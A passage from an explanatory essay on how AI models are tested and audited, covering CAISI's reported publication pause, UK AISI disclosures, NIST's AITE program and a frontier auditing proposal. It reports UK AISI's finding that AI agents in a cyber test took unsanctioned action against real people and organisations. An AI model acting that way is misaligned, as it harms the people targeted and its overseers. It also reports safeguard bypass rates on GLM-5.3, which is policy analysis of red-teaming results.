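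SB 53 goes further in one way, by protecting employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, not to journalists. An engineer on another team who came across an unfavorable test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which is mainly about lawbreaking.

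The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labor law already protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It may be more useful to that engineer than California's new law.

### A federal tester and a reported order to stop publishing

The US government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so an American agency has already reported on American models by name.

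The Trump administration renamed the center and gave it a new mandate in June 2025. In May 2026, the center signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It was already working with OpenAI and Anthropic.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. Under the order, companies may voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). A draft had reportedly allowed 90 days. Agencies must also build a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. Senator Josh Hawley called for mandatory participation, which a bill he wrote with Senator Richard Blumenthal would require.

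The order gave the classified work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The last of these was poorly equipped for it because the administration had cut its staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center. Officials finished the framework for voluntary testing in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House still hadn't published it.

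A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was reportedly among the officials who gave the instruction, and that CAISI was to continue testing internally. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, without confirming or denying the instruction.

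The security reasons are also second-hand. The Journal reported that the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to withhold some information, because a report that explained how testers got a model to break into a network could serve as a manual.

The risk of helping attackers is a much weaker reason to withhold the score. Anthropic had already announced in April that Mythos could build sophisticated cyberattacks without help, so attackers would have learned little from a government report of the same ability. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes the argument of Canada's AI safety institute that evaluators should be as open as possible about what they tested and how, and withhold only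 sensitive details such as weapons-related questions and ways around safeguards.

Members of Congress objected for different reasons. In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help American researchers and discourage companies from using unsafe Chinese models. He also noted that the order let the NSA's director decide when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers.

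In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to justify the reported block. He also asked whether CAISI would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, because it had reportedly stopped publishing those results. The same month, several senators sent a letter, published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), complaining instead about opaque, case-by-case limits on access to American models.

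### What CAISI published afterwards

CAISI continued to publish model assessments after the Journal's report. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out five weeks later, on July 17, and CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of another model, Kimi K3, on July 23. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites a third, on GLM-5.3, from September 17. A November Associated Press story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), therefore overstated the change when it reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

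All three models are Chinese. The other recent items on NIST's publications list are guidance, including NIST's November draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much a model adds to what people can do. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the president's preferred term, and the center has renamed itself CAISSI to match.) If officials did order a pause, either it was short or it didn't apply to Chinese models.

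CAISI's published evaluations mostly covered Chinese models even before the order, so the order may not explain its silence about American companies. It had published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covered another Chinese model, released in November 2025. The last assessments devoted to named American models seem to be the joint ones from 2024.

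The recent reports do include American models for comparison. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of break-in, while the leading models achieved it about 20 times on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do.

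In a report about Kimi K3, 28.5 steps is a sign that the United States is ahead, though the same figure would be a warning in a report about the American models. The text gives only an average and doesn't name the models behind it, so readers can't tell which company's model is the most dangerous, or by how much.

Access probably explains part of this pattern. The Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone, including CAISI, can download and run them without an agreement with the company. The Michigan hospital that tested Epic's sepsis model was in a similar position. CAISI needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased American model, and it could lose that cooperation by publishing a harsh report.

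Given its mandate, the center also has little to gain from embarrassing an American company. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the government, and lists among its tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensuring American dominance of international standards. This doesn't make its work on Chinese models unreliable. For example, it reported that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models, a favorable finding it would have left out if it were producing propaganda.

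The center is also weak. According to the Associated Press, it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth as much as its British counterpart. One director lasted four days in April and the next resigned in July. Two unnamed former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought the connection might bring the center more prominence and money.

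Competitors can fill some of the gap by testing each other's models. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. A company has strong reasons both to run tests its competitor would rather skip and to choose tests its own model passes.

### Britain's institute names the models

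The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been more willing to publish bad news about American models. In July 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyberattack ability it had ever observed. Such high scores can also serve as advertising, so companies may not mind them much.

The institute's next disclosure reflected badly on everyone involved. In August, UK AISI reported that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies whose models were involved, and adds that agents can do this kind of harm even when nobody is deliberately misusing them.

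This result was also embarrassing for the institute, because the agents had acted during its own test and it had to change its procedures afterwards. The institute could have told only the companies, but it disclosed the result publicly, which is better evidence of its independence than reports on other people's mistakes.

However, UK AISI's access to unreleased models depends on the developers' goodwill. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary", and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announces a similar agreement. A company that disliked a finding could offer less access next time. The institute still has some leverage, because a developer that withdrew after a bad report would face questions, and any developer can gain credibility from being tested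 by a respected government body. But Britain and the United States both rely on consent for this kind of testing, so the difference in what they publish comes from something else, such as money, political independence or the choices of the people in charge.

### Tests on data the developer has never seen

In July 2026 another part of NIST started the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a program that could be especially useful for out-of-distribution results. It was announced with three tasks in which models interpret images from quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026).

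In NIST's program, data providers volunteer a dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it, and model providers volunteer a model. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment so that developers can't train on the questions. Under NIST's road map (2026), a public leaderboard will list each eligible model by name, with the dataset, task, measure, score and the score's uncertainty. The program opened with results from one model, and NIST hopes it will eventually run hundreds of tests.

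Suppose the owner of the dim factory submits 1,000 photographs of welds. The owner has a real interest in the answer and has chosen the test, and the weld company can't tune its model to the pictures or try five batches and keep the best. It also can't blend the result with a more flattering one, because each dataset gets its own score.

AITE is therefore most useful for preventing results from appearing in a form that hides them. It also prevents one kind of weak test, in which the model has already seen the questions. It wouldn't detect a dangerous ability that takes weeks of effort to draw out, and isn't meant to. Depending on who supplies it, data that a developer hasn't seen can still be very similar to data that it has, in which case the test is fair but not out-of-distribution.

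AITE's main weakness is that developers decide whether to enter, so some models may never be tested. For example, suppose the accuracy of ten weld models in dim light runs from 60% to 87% in steps of three points, with an average of 73.5%. If each company has a good idea of its own model's accuracy and only those above 75% enter, the leaderboard will show four models with an average of 82.5%. Every score would be correct, but a factory owner would overestimate how accurate the models for sale generally are.

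A company could still withhold a score after the test. NIST plans to publish results, but the road map doesn't settle whether a company can withdraw after seeing a bad one, or what makes a model "eligible". Arena lets companies withdraw unreleased models, which is how dozens of scores disappeared. NIST could easily make entry final, although that might deter some entrants. It also intends to cover open-source models, which it could test without waiting for anyone to volunteer.

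### Auditing the whole company

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed audits closer to financial audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Private auditors with deep access to confidential information would check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices. They would examine the whole organization, including models it uses only internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that public information rarely shows "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

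The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. The auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and can mainly vouch for a particular system. The paper recommends this level for leading developers generally.
- **AAL-2** involves more confidential access, less reliance on the company's word and a view of risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
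- **AAL-3** would have auditors take still less on trust. Nobody can do this yet, for both technical and organizational reasons.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. This isn't feasible yet either.

The last of these matters most for unfavorable results. At the two levels now within reach, a company determined to hide a test might succeed. An AAL-1 audit could even make things worse if readers thought the auditors had looked everywhere. This is presumably why Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its level.

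Other parts of the proposal would help sooner. Auditors could choose their own measures instead of confirming the developer's, so a developer could no longer avoid a bad result just by picking an easy test. Findings would expire when the model or its surroundings changed. Standard contracts would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. A government-backed body, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, would audit the auditors.

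Cost is an obvious objection to the proposal, but a shortage of qualified auditors may be a bigger one. METR's study of a single question at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. The proposal covers four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. One study of that size for each kind of risk at five companies would take 50 people eleven weeks. Repeating the studies every quarter would keep them busy nearly all year, and many audits would be larger. Few people have the right skills, and AI companies can pay them more. Brundage and colleagues recognize that the profession would have to grow quickly without lowering its standards, and they propose accrediting auditors. But accreditation doesn't by itself produce more experts, and strict standards could worsen the shortage at first.

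If the audited company pays for the audit, the auditor has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat. The paper calls for urgent work on alternatives and suggests that insurers and government buyers could create demand by requiring audits. An insurer would be a useful ally because it loses money when it underestimates a risk, but it has no need to share what it learns with the public.

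The secrecy is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues argue that much of the important evidence should stay confidential, so the public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the board and executives would see the full version. As in banking, this works only if someone who reads the full report can make the company act. A regulator could do that more reliably than the directors, but under the proposal regulators would see the full report only "in some cases".

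Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper. These organizations already evaluate models for AI companies and might get more work if auditing spread. That is a reason to look closely at the details, particularly who accredits whom, but not much of a reason to reject the idea, since most of the people who know how little outside evaluators can currently see are outside evaluators themselves.
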